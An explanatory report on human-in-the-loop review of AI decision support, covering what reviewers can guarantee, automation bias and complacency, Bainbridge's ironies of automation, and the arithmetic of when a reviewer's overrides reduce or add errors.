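# Human-in-the-loop design for AI decision support: what it can and cannot guarantee

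## What a human in the loop is and what it is meant to guarantee

A human in the loop is a person who must act on each case before an automated system's output takes effect. In AI decision support, the software usually recommends and a professional then decides. For example, a radiologist confirms or corrects a marked scan, a judge weighs a risk score before passing sentence, or a recruiter picks from a list of suggested candidates. The professional is the reviewer, and a decision that departs from the recommendation is an override. According to BMJ (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them.

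A routine task in cardiology shows the parts. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, gave 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year medical students, 40 recorded heart sounds each to classify with an AI system's help. A case opens with a short patient description on a laptop screen: age group, sex and the point on the chest where the recording came from. Next comes the recommendation, a single word, "normal" or "abnormal". The physician then plays the recording through headphones, as often as they wish, while the screen displays the same sound as two kinds of graph. Last, the physician enters "normal" or "abnormal". That entry is the diagnosis, and until it exists the recommendation has no effect. (Half of the group worked in a different order. They listened and committed to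 an answer first, saw the recommendation second, and could then revise.)

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Software in this role is decision support. It recommends, scores or ranks, and a person formally decides. But the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that such a system has already selected the relevant data and drawn inferences from them before the person sees anything. The heart-sound system left the physician more room to judge than most such systems do, because the physician heard the whole recording. A recruiter who reads only the top of a ranked list does not see what the software left out.

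A human in the loop differs from a human on the loop in what happens when the person does nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the human in the loop to a gate, because no decision comes out without the person's contribution. With a human on the loop, the system acts by default while the person watches and may step in. The two are adjacent levels on a well-known scale of automation from 2000. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it allows the human a limited time to veto. The screens might look almost identical, but if the reviewer is away, the process stops at level 5 and continues at level 6.

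When humans are out of the loop, the system operates without them. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) gives the example of collision detection, where people may react too slowly to help. One machine can combine these arrangements. Baum and Laux describe a car that waits for the driver's confirmation before changing lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency before any driver could intervene.

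Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as "in the loop" even when it has become routine. The term therefore describes a person's place in the causal chain and does not specify how much attention they pay. Someone who approves every case without looking is still in the loop, though Baum and Laux do not call that person an overseer.

Machine-learning researchers also apply "human in the loop" to people who label training data, a sense that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists beside older ones from aviation and autonomous weapons. Labelling is a different job and is not covered below. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) reserves the term for processes that an AI system drives with occasional human intervention, and prefers "AI-in-the-loop" for decision support. The physician with the headphones is still in the loop by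 Baum and Laux's test, because no diagnosis exists until she enters one.

In-the-loop review is currently the usual way to deploy AI where errors have serious consequences. The practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that it is the default, and many expected a move to on-the-loop supervision as confidence in the systems grows.

### Five claims for the reviewer

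People expect a good deal from this arrangement and seldom spell out what. *Humanwashing* (2026) complains that claims of automatic oversight and better performance from a human in the loop fill the web to the point of dominating AI-generated search summaries. In clinical guidance, *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) finds frequent calls for human oversight and little on where to place it or how to tell whether it works. Part of the difficulty is that one phrase bundles together several promises, each of which needs its own test:

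- Improvement: a person with the AI's recommendation decides better than an unaided person.
- Case errors: the reviewer catches individual wrong recommendations from a system that otherwise works as intended.
- Malfunction: the reviewer notices when the system itself has become unreliable.
- Fairness: the reviewer corrects recommendations that treat people unfairly.
- Answerability: someone can explain the decision, reverse it and answer for it.

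Improvement over an unaided person is also called augmentation. Synergy is a stricter test, because the person and AI together must beat whichever of them does better alone. If a physician alone gets 75 percent of cases right, the software alone 90 percent, and the two together 82 percent, there is augmentation without synergy. Whether that counts as success depends on what the clinic would otherwise use, since the combination scores seven points higher than the physician alone but eight points lower than the software alone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats synergy as the most demanding goal of oversight, above detecting errors and above taking over when the system fails.

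Reviewers need different evidence to detect case errors and system malfunctions. A case error is one wrong output, and the reviewer can in principle find it by examining the case itself, for example by listening to the heart or reading the scan. A system malfunction is a lasting fall in reliability, and Schlicker and colleagues list technical faults, drifting data, faulty inputs and cyberattacks among its causes. A reviewer can't detect a malfunction from a single case, because a sound system also makes errors. If errors are independent, a system that is right 90 percent of the time will make two or more mistakes in about a quarter of runs of ten cases. A system that has slipped to 80 percent will make one mistake or none in more than a third of such runs. Even a reviewer who recognised every error would therefore struggle to tell the two systems apart after ten cases, and most reviewers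 miss some errors.

The remedies also differ. An override repairs one case but leaves the fault in place for the next patient. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) therefore also calls for "stop-the-line" authority, which lets an operator halt the whole system on suspicion of a systemic fault, without fear of reprisal. Gaube and colleagues divide the work between people. In their example of an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans, a radiologist corrects the report on a given patient, while clinical safety officers watch for drift across many patients. Under that design, the malfunction claim hardly depends on the frontline reviewer. This may be wise, but it differs from what most people picture when they hear that a doctor checks every result.

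*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats inaccuracy and unfairness as distinct targets of oversight. Unfairness, too, may be visible only across many decisions, since one rejected application rarely shows whether equally qualified women and men had the same chance. Kaya and Bogers measured something close to this at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, across nearly 59,000 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. Recruiters working alone produced lists of candidates that were fairer by gender than the recommender system's lists, and recruiters who looked at the system's suggestions before searching for themselves produced the fairest lists of all. The recruiters chose which vacancies to use the suggestions for, so the comparison was not randomised. Jobindex also hides names, photographs and gender from its recruiters, so the fairness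 of the combined lists probably did not come from recruiters spotting and correcting unfair suggestions.

The European Data Protection Supervisor describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system without that design. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

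Answerability concerns who can account for a decision more than how good the decision is. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* observes that when an AI system serves as decision support, the physician might bear responsibility as the final decision maker, whom others expect to have verified the output. To explain a decision, the reviewer needs some access to the grounds for it, and to reverse it, she needs the authority as well as the technical means. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. The law has its own requirements, and philosophers call control meaningful when a person can understand, judge and change an outcome, in addition to having formal authority over it.

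### When one claim holds and another fails

The heart sound study shows how widely the claims can differ. Schlicker and colleagues wrote the recommendations themselves and lowered their accuracy in steps, from 90 percent in the first ten cases to 60, then 50, then zero. They had told the physicians beforehand that the system was 96 percent accurate in validation.

Every correct diagnosis in the last ten cases was therefore an override. The physicians caught 58 percent of the system's errors, though random guessing would have caught 50 percent because there were only two possible answers. Most of them did not notice that the system was malfunctioning. Afterwards, 6 of the 48 volunteered that it had become less reliable, and 18 reported this when the researchers asked directly whether anything had changed. A person can evidently overrule a system repeatedly without concluding that it is malfunctioning.

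The guarantee of improvement also failed. From the second set of ten cases onwards, the answers physicians gave after seeing the recommendation were worse than the unaided first answers that half of the group had recorded. They were still better than the recommendations themselves, so a hospital that compared its staff only with the software would have judged the review a success. In a real clinic, physicians would still have been answerable, at least formally, because each wrong diagnosis would have had a physician's name under it. The experiment did not set out to test fairness.

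The setting was artificial. The reliability of the advice fell sharply within a single sitting, and in the last ten cases the picture and sound came from different recordings, so the separate effects of the bad advice and the mismatch are unknown. A slower decline might be even harder to notice.

### Names for the errors

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output instead of seeking and weighing the evidence oneself. Mosier and Skitka, whose wording Schlicker and colleagues adopt, called it "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information-seeking and processing". For example, a physician shows automation bias by reading the automated result "normal" and then letting the heart recording play without listening for a murmur.

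The resulting mistakes take two forms. In a commission error, the reviewer acts on a wrong recommendation. For example, a physician sends a patient with a healthy heart for tests because the system labeled the heart "abnormal". In an omission error, the reviewer misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a bleed in a part of the scan the software left unmarked.

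Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong, for whatever reason. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with AI suggestions, 12 of 40 of which were deliberately wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. Because the researchers planted the errors, the result depends little on the age of the technology. Automation bias is one explanation, but overreliance can have other causes. The EDPS describes Polish job centres where some local managers discouraged or forbade advisers to override a profiling system. An adviser who follows the system on a manager's orders may still have weighed the evidence well.

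Underreliance is the opposite fault, rejecting the AI when it is right. Each such rejection is a false override. For the first ten heart sounds, the recommendations were 90 percent correct, but the physicians who received them were only 81 percent correct, so they must have rejected a correct recommendation in at least one case in twelve. Both faults can occur in the same setting. In a trial of AI assistance for scoring sleep recordings, *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports that one scorer accepted the system's false alarms, and it also reports signs that others left part of the system's help unused. Any measure of review needs the rates of both faults, because a reviewer can avoid false overrides by accepting everything or avoid overreliance by rejecting everything.

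### Which evidence can test which claim

Theory and arithmetic can show when a checker could help, but not whether one does in a given workplace. Laboratory experimenters know the right answers and can plant wrong advice, so they can test whether reviewers improve decisions and catch errors in individual cases. They can also test whether reviewers notice malfunctions or unfairness if they build those faults in. Randomised field trials test whether reviewers improve real decisions, and sometimes whether they make them fairer. Records from systems in use show how often reviewers override the advice and how long they take, but nobody can tell a caught error from a mistaken override without knowing the right answer. Studies over months show whether reviewers keep the skill they need to catch errors and notice malfunctions. Inquiries after harm can trace why nobody noticed a malfunction or an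 unfair rule, and who answered for it, but they start from failures and so cannot give a failure rate. Legal and philosophical standards provide the criteria for judging the other evidence on answerability.

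## Human-factors theory: why checking a machine is hard for people

Human factors is the study of how people perform when they work with machines. Most of its older research on automation comes from aircraft and process plants such as power stations, where an operator watches automatic controls and takes over if they fail. The physicians in the heart-sound study were in a similar position, and most of them did not notice that their software had become unreliable.

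The subject became more urgent after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States. Investigators found that operator errors had contributed to the accident, and managers, designers and regulators called for systems without operators. Strauch, in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), counts the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge among those who explained why removing operators would make matters worse.

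### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983) argues in *Ironies of Automation* that designers who think operators are unreliable automate every task they can. Operators are left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. The operators must usually watch the automatic controls and take over when something goes wrong.

Taking over requires skills that operators no longer practise. An experienced operator can move a plant smoothly to a new output level with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. Physical skill fades without use, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may handle the controls like a beginner. She then cannot easily tell whether a swing comes from the fault or from her own correction. Her knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they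 use often. Yet she has to take over when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than normal operation.

Bainbridge also reported a concern that the first generation of people monitoring automated systems relied on skills from their years of manual control, which later generations would never acquire. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites studies that report similar losses of skill among people who use AI.

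Bainbridge called monitoring an automatic controller "an impossible task" for a human operator. A company installs the controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check it. The computer weighs more variables, more quickly, than a person can follow in real time, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear how the same judgement could pick out the bad ones.

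That conclusion is too strong for some kinds of review. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A pharmacist may not know the best drug for a patient but can see at once that the patient is allergic to the proposed one. A reviewer may also have information that the system lacks. The argument is strongest when the person and the software work from the same data and the software interprets that data better.

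The obvious remedies have weaknesses too. An alarm draws attention to a fault, but someone must notice if the alarm itself stops working. Managers can require operators to write down readings at intervals, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. Training helps, but operators of the most reliable systems may need the most, because they get the least experience with faults. Operators may also dislike a job that is boring but carries great responsibility. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators switched the process to manual control.

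### Why reviewers miss errors

Attention declines the longer a person keeps watch. Bainbridge drew on experiments that the psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1950 when she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. She therefore wanted audible automatic alarms to monitor for unlikely faults.

Rare errors are hard to catch even for a fresh reviewer, because most of her doubts will be unfounded. Suppose a system errs in 1 percent of cases, and a reviewer doubts 80 percent of its wrong recommendations and 10 percent of its right ones. In 1,000 cases she will doubt 8 of the 10 wrong recommendations, but also 99 of the 990 right ones, so only about 7 percent of her doubts are justified. If she spends ten minutes on each doubt, she needs more than two hours of checking to find each error. If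 the system erred in 20 percent of cases, two-thirds of her doubts would be justified. A reviewer of a good system may therefore reasonably learn to ignore her weaker doubts, and so miss some errors.

Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to keep operators alert by artificially raising the system's failure rate, because they would stop trusting it.

When a system is usually right, people also turn their attention elsewhere and check it less, which researchers call complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), reviewed the experiments and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It need not reflect a character flaw. A busy nurse who stops rechecking a reliable monitor may be using her time well on most days, though she could miss a failure. According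 to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, handing control back to the operator at intervals can prevent complacency.

Complacency and automation bias lead to different mistakes. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied the first failure after a run of correct automated help. They linked automation bias to incorrect advice, which can lead to commission errors, and complacency to missing advice, which can lead to omission errors.

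Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. A physician who reads the system's "normal" before listening to a heart has to find a reason to disagree, but if she listens first, she can compare the system's answer with her own. Anchoring probably matters more in decision support than in a control room, where much of what an operator sees is instrument readings rather than conclusions.

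### The out-of-the-loop problem

Situation awareness means noticing what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. People who only watch an automated process tend to lose it. According to slides from SA Technologies, the engineer Mica Endsley's firm, operators then have trouble detecting that a system has failed and working out what state it is in. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. "Out of the loop" refers to a person's understanding, so someone who is formally in the loop because they must approve every case can still have this problem.

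In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Kiris had people do a navigation task with help from an expert system, an older kind of advice software, and then made the software fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended on how much control they kept over the task. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, in which people took in information less well because they did not have to use it.

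Older observations fit this explanation. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came to the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must take over suddenly does not have that time. Strauch cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people who controlled a system by hand detected failures better than people who monitored an automated one.

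Operators can also misunderstand what the automation is doing. SA Technologies lists as an example the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 on its approach to Strasbourg. The crew may have meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but instead set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. If so, they didn't realize that the aircraft's settings didn't match their plan.

### Four stages that software can take over

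How badly people lose touch depends partly on which piece of the work the software does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, argued that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. They divided tasks into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A hospital could automate any of them in the care of a patient who may have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection:

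- Gathering: the software collects temperature, pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results, and puts the abnormal values at the top of the screen. The doctor works out what they mean.
- Analysing: the software combines the values into an estimate that sepsis is likely. The doctor decides what to do about it.
- Choosing: the software recommends a particular antibiotic and dose. The doctor approves, changes or rejects the order.
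- Acting: a pump delivers the drug.

Each stage can be automated to a greater or lesser degree. At the choice stage, the software might list several antibiotics, recommend one, or order one unless the doctor objects in time. A hospital can automate some stages more than others, for instance by fully automating diagnosis but letting the doctor choose the treatment alone. In practice, analysis and choice can be hard to separate. The heart-sound software only analysed a recording, but its output was also the exact answer the physician had to enter.

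Eighteen experiments that compared lighter with heavier automation of the same task show a trade-off. In the 16 that measured performance while the automation worked, more automation generally went with better performance. The average rank correlation was 0.51, on a scale from −1 (more automation always goes with worse performance) to 1 (always with better). Nine experiments also measured performance when the automation failed completely and people had to do the task by hand. There the average correlation was −0.34, so people who had received more automated help generally did worse. The analysis used only the order of the results, so these figures show how consistently performance rose or fell, not by how much.

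The trade-off was much steeper in the six experiments that moved from automated analysis to automated choice or action, with correlations of 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. One plausible explanation is that people who choose actions themselves stay more aware of the situation. If so, a doctor who sees "sepsis likely" and picks the antibiotic would be better prepared for a software failure than one who approves an order. But the researchers looked for this boundary after seeing the overall results, and not all six experiments measured recovery from a breakdown, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

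A designer has to decide how much recovery ability to give up for better routine performance. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved, but the 18 experiments showed no sign of a level below which routine performance improves without any loss of recovery ability.

### What a designer must settle first

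Taken together, these mechanisms give a designer several questions to answer before adding automation. The sepsis software can serve as the example again.

- Which stage should the software automate? If doctors must be able to treat patients during an outage, there is a case for stopping at analysis and leaving the choice of drug to them. If outages are rare and a backup exists, the hospital may reasonably accept more automation.
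- What is left for the reviewer to do? "Approve the order" is too vague. The doctor needs to know what she is checking, such as allergies or another explanation for the fever, and needs access to the original readings. Bainbridge argued that if a person must check the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should reach them by methods, and at a speed, that the person can follow. This may mean using a less efficient method.
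- How much work will the checking add? Bainbridge describes a study by Ephrath in which computer help made performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer as well. In the 18 experiments, 12 recorded how much workload people felt. It fell with more automation in six, rose in two and showed no clear relation in four.
- How will a failure become visible? Automatic controls can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". If the laboratory feed stops, the sepsis software should show that results are missing and should not go on calculating from yesterday's values.
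- What will the reviewer learn about past decisions? Knowledge of how a process behaves develops through use and feedback. A doctor who never hears whether her patients turned out to have an infection cannot learn when the software tends to be wrong.
- How will the reviewer stay in practice? Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or else time on a simulator. No simulator can reproduce unknown faults, so training must also cover general strategies for solving problems. A Financial Times column, The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, reports that airlines teach pilots how automated modes can fail and encourage them to fly by hand occasionally. On the ward, doctors could assess some patients before seeing the software's estimate.

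The answers can conflict. If doctors first assess every patient without the software, they keep their skills and avoid anchoring, but the hospital may save no time. The theory provides no way to weigh time saved today against skill available in an emergency. That trade-off depends on how often the software fails and how much harm a failure does.

### From the control room to a single recommendation

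Some specialists doubt how far these findings apply, even within industry. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with another researcher, David Kaber, that models of automation based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They want researchers to move from constrained, artificial tasks towards the problems that designers of real workplaces face. The participants were students in all but four of the 18 experiments. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on partially automated driving as mixed. Some studies found that it left drivers with a poor level of mental workload, and others found levels similar to manual driving.

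The most important difference between reviewing one AI recommendation at a time and running a plant is the kind of failure people face. In the breakdown experiments, the automation stopped and people had to do its work, so the results measure how well people recover. A reviewer instead has to detect a wrong recommendation that looks just like a right one. The closest pooled evidence is on situation awareness, because that measure included cases where people followed wrong advice or missed a problem that the automation had not flagged. Awareness fell with more automation in five of 11 experiments, showed no effect in four and rose in two. The case against heavy automation is therefore weaker for spotting bad advice than for taking over after a breakdown.

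How well people can check a machine also depends on how much time they have. A pilot may have seconds to act, while a doctor or a loan officer can often stop and look again. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. An employer can take that time away by setting a quota of cases per hour.

Mackworth's half-hour result does not carry over directly either, because a reviewer who must respond to every case is not watching a quiet display. She can still become inattentive if nearly every response is the same. Each heart recording or loan application is a separate case, so she can judge it without remembering the last one, but she does need to remember earlier cases to notice a malfunction.

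Designers can use the theory to identify conditions that are likely to make checking worse: rare errors, competing tasks, seeing the machine's answer first, hidden failures and no practice. The theory cannot predict what share of wrong recommendations a given radiologist or judge will catch, because that depends on the case, the person's expertise and the other evidence available.

AI agents carry out many steps by themselves, so overseeing them is closer to control-room work. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agents produce intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them, and ask for permission so often that some users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

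## The arithmetic of review: when a checker reduces errors

Suppose a clinic knows what share of wrong recommendations its reviewers catch. It still can't tell whether review makes its decisions more accurate, because reviewers also override recommendations that were right. The answer depends on three numbers:

- *e* is the share of the AI's recommendations that are wrong.
- *d* is the share of those wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects. Replacing one wrong answer with another does not count.
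- *f* is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer overrides. These are the false overrides.

Without review, the error rate is *e*. With review, the errors the reviewer misses remain, which is *e*(1 − *d*) of all cases, and her false overrides add (1 − *e*)*f*. The final error rate is therefore:

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review reduces errors if this is lower than *e*, which happens when her corrections, *ed*, outnumber her false overrides, (1 − *e*)*f*. Dividing both by *ef* gives the condition:

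*d*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

The left side is how many times more likely the reviewer is to correct a wrong recommendation than to override a right one. The right side is the number of right recommendations for every wrong one.

Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 AI recommendations, correcting half of the wrong ones (*d* = 50 percent) and overriding 2 percent of the right ones (*f* = 2 percent). If the AI errs in 5 percent of cases, the reviewer misses 250 of the 500 wrong recommendations and overrides 190 of the 9,500 right ones, so errors fall from 500 to 440. Review helps here because *d*/*f* is 25, which is greater than the ratio of right to wrong recommendations, 19.

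If the AI errs in only 1 percent of 10,000 cases, the same reviewer misses 50 of the 100 wrong recommendations and overrides 198 of the 9,900 right ones, so errors rise from 100 to 248. Her review reduces errors only when the AI errs in more than about 3.8 percent of cases.

### Why a better AI makes review harder to justify

The reviewer was equally good in both examples, but with the better AI she had fewer errors to correct and more correct recommendations that she could wrongly override. If the AI's error rate is 1 percent and she catches half the errors, she can override only about one correct recommendation in 200 and still break even. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, the limit is about one in 2,000. In practice *d* may fall as well, because people who rarely see an error tend to check less closely.

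Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, estimated how human review affects accuracy as models improve. In 2024, they paid American adults to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, with help from GPT-4o, then a leading model. In an August 2026 revision, they used the responses to predict results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model with web access. With GPT-4o, people who saw the AI's estimate and decided every case themselves would get 74.1 percent right, slightly better than the AI's 73.3 percent. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they would get 83.0 percent right, but the AI alone would get 86.4 percent. The prediction assumes that people respond to a given estimate the same way whichever model it comes from, and the researchers did not test this with the newer model.

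A clinic might keep the reviewer in case the AI malfunctions. Suppose a fault raises the AI's error rate from 1 to 10 percent. The reviewer from the example would then cut errors from 1,000 to 680 per 10,000 cases, or 320 fewer. But while the system works normally, she adds 148 errors per 10,000 cases. She would reduce total errors only if the fault affected nearly a third or more of all cases. An alarm that detects the fault and brings in reviewers only then would do better, if the clinic could build a reliable one.

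### When one error costs more than another

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. At the 1 percent error rate, the reviewer corrects 50 AI errors and adds 198 false overrides. Leaving aside the reviewer's salary, review is still worthwhile if a missed AI error is more than about four times as harmful as a false override (198 divided by 50). This could easily be true in cancer screening, if the AI error is a missed tumour and the false override is an unnecessary second scan.

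However, a false override can also be the more harmful mistake. If the AI correctly marks a scan with a tumour as abnormal and the radiologist changes it to normal, the tumour is missed. A hospital should therefore do the calculation separately for "normal" and "abnormal" recommendations. It might conclude that radiologists should check every "normal" recommendation but need a colleague's agreement to override an "abnormal" one.

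### Adding a second reviewer

Whether a second reviewer helps depends on what happens when the two reviewers disagree and whether they miss the same errors. The table uses the example with 500 wrong recommendations in 10,000. Each reviewer catches half of the wrong recommendations and overrides 2 percent of the right ones. "Independent" means that each reviewer is equally likely to catch an error whether or not the other catches it. "Shared" means that both miss exactly the same errors. In both cases, the reviewers override right recommendations independently of each other.

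| Arrangement | AI errors corrected | False overrides | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| One reviewer | 250 | 190 | 440 |
| Two, either can override, independent misses | 375 | 376 | 501 |
| Two, either can override, shared misses | 250 | 376 | 626 |
| Two, both must object, independent misses | 125 | 4 | 379 |
| Two, both must object, shared misses | 250 | 4 | 254 |

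If either reviewer can override the AI, the second one catches more errors but also doubles the false overrides, and the gain disappears. If both reviewers miss the same errors, the second catches nothing new and only adds false overrides. Requiring both to object works better here because two people rarely make the same false objection. It also adds little work, since the second reviewer only needs to see the cases the first one objected to, which number fewer than 500. If a missed error is very harmful, though, letting either reviewer override may still be better.

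Two reviewers are likely to miss the same errors if they trained in the same place, look at the same blurred image or have already seen the AI's answer. A reviewer can also miss the same errors as the AI. But in the fact-checking experiment, people's unaided judgements correlated only weakly with GPT-4o's estimates (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones), so people had something to add. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model correlation neglect, the mistake of treating AI advice as independent of one's own information when both rest partly on the same evidence. For example, a doctor who reads a misleading referral letter may feel reassured when the AI agrees with her, without considering that the AI also used the letter.

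### What a case quota does to the result

A reviewer who must review 500 cases in an eight-hour day has 58 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. If 25 of them need ten minutes each, she has 29 seconds for each of the others. For comparison, people in the first stage of the fact-checking experiment took 47 seconds on average to judge a single statement.

At 500 cases a day, she needs 20 working days to review our 10,000 cases. If the AI errs in 5 percent of cases, her review prevents 60 errors, or one for every two hours and forty minutes of work. If rushing made her catch less than 38 percent of the AI's errors instead of 50 percent, and her false overrides stayed the same, her review would make the decisions worse.

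### Telling right from wrong advice, and deciding when to object

A reviewer can catch more errors by getting better at recognising them or by objecting more often. Signal detection theory, which statisticians and psychologists developed in the 1950s, distinguishes between the two, and Langer and colleagues apply it to human oversight of AI.

Suppose every recommendation leaves the reviewer with some amount of doubt. Wrong recommendations cause more doubt on average, but some wrong ones look convincing and some right ones look odd. She objects when her doubt passes a certain threshold. If she lowers the threshold, she catches more errors and also makes more false overrides. How well she can tell the two kinds of recommendation apart is her sensitivity, usually written *d*′ (unrelated to the *d* above). It is the distance between the average doubt caused by wrong and by right recommendations,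 measured in standard deviations:

*d*′ = *z*(*d*) − *z*(*f*)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve. It is 0 for 50 percent and −2.05 for 2 percent, so our reviewer's sensitivity is 0 − (−2.05) = 2.05. In the next table, her sensitivity stays fixed and only her threshold changes. The final columns show errors per 10,000 cases, calculated from unrounded catch rates.

| Right recommendations overridden | Wrong recommendations corrected | Errors if AI errs in 5% (500 without review) | Errors if AI errs in 1% (100 without review) |
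|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 1,060 | 1,012 |
| 2% | 50% | 440 | 248 |
| 0.7% | 34% | 395 | 135 |
| 0.05% | 11% | 451 | 94 |

The reviewer who catches 78 percent of the AI's errors more than doubles the number of wrong decisions by overriding correct ones, even though she might look like the best in the department. With the better AI, she does best by objecting only when she is almost certain it is wrong. She then misses 89 of 100 errors but still improves the result slightly. Telling staff to be more sceptical would make the result worse in this case, unless missed errors do much more harm than false overrides.

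A large improvement requires higher sensitivity, which might come from better evidence, more time or training. Gaube and colleagues list poorly designed interfaces and too little viewing time among the reasons people miss the relevant cues.

Overall accuracy can hide the difference between sensitivity and threshold. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of two people trying to recognise faces they saw earlier among an equal number of new ones. One correctly identifies 84 percent of the old faces and 84 percent of the new ones. The other recognises 98 percent of the old faces but also claims to have seen half of the new ones, so her overall accuracy is 74 percent rather than 84. Both have a sensitivity of about 2, but the second person says "seen it" more readily.

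AI advice can shift a person's threshold for saying yes without changing their overall accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people word puzzles and asked whether the words contained a given theme. Some received a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. They were about as accurate as people without AI, but they needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. People who could explore the evidence with AI help but got no recommendation had roughly the same threshold as the unaided group. The study measured thresholds for answering the puzzles, so it does not directly show how reviewers decide when to override an AI.

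### Sending only some cases to people

If review helps where the AI often errs and hurts where it rarely does, an organisation could send people only the doubtful cases, an approach called selective automation. Agarwal and colleagues worked out the rule for deciding which cases to send when the decision is yes or no. The rule requires the AI's estimates to be calibrated, so that 90 percent of the statements it rates 90 percent likely to be true are true. Answering "true" to all of those statements is then right 90 percent of the time, so a person should get them only if people who see a 90 percent estimate are right more often than that.

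In the study's first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements with GPT-4o's estimate on the screen. When the estimate was 50 percent, the AI's answer was no better than a coin toss, but people were right 62 percent of the time. When it was below 33 percent or above 69 percent, people did worse than if they had followed the AI, mainly because they trusted their own information too much.

The researchers then tested the resulting rule on new participants. When the AI decided the cases with clear estimates and people decided the rest, 74.9 percent of answers were correct. When people decided every case with the AI's estimate in view, 72.3 percent were correct, slightly less than the AI alone. Showing people the estimate made almost no difference on the cases that went to them, so nearly all the benefit came from dividing the work.

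An earlier study of radiologists, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), similarly concluded that unless radiologists' mistakes in using AI predictions can be corrected, the best design rarely assigns a case to a person with AI assistance. Researchers have since tested selective automation on patients.

The gain may shrink as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues predict that with GPT-5.6 Sol, the best split would still send 14 percent of statements to people but would beat full automation by less than half a percentage point.

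The benefit of selective review depends on knowing which cases the AI is likely to get wrong. In the earlier example, where the AI errs in 500 of 10,000 cases, the clinic could send our reviewer only the 2,000 cases with the least certain estimates. If those contain 400 of the 500 errors, she corrects 200 and makes 32 false overrides. That leaves 332 errors, compared with 440 when she reviews everything, and she has five times as long for each case. If the estimates' certainty is unrelated to where the AI errs, her 2,000 cases contain only 100 errors. She corrects 50 and makes 38 false overrides, which leaves 488 errors.

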